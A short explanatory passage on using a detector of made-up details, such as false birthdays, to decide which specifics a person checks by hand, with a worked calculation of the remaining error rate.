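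In such cases, a detector can help a person decide what to check by hand. If the 1,000 specifics in the example were birthdays, the detector would flag 310 of them. Someone who checked those could restore the 70 correct dates and remove the 240 false ones, with less than a third of the work of checking everything. The 60 false dates the detector missed would remain among the 760 shown, so the error rate would be 7.9%, only slightly lower than with the detector alone.
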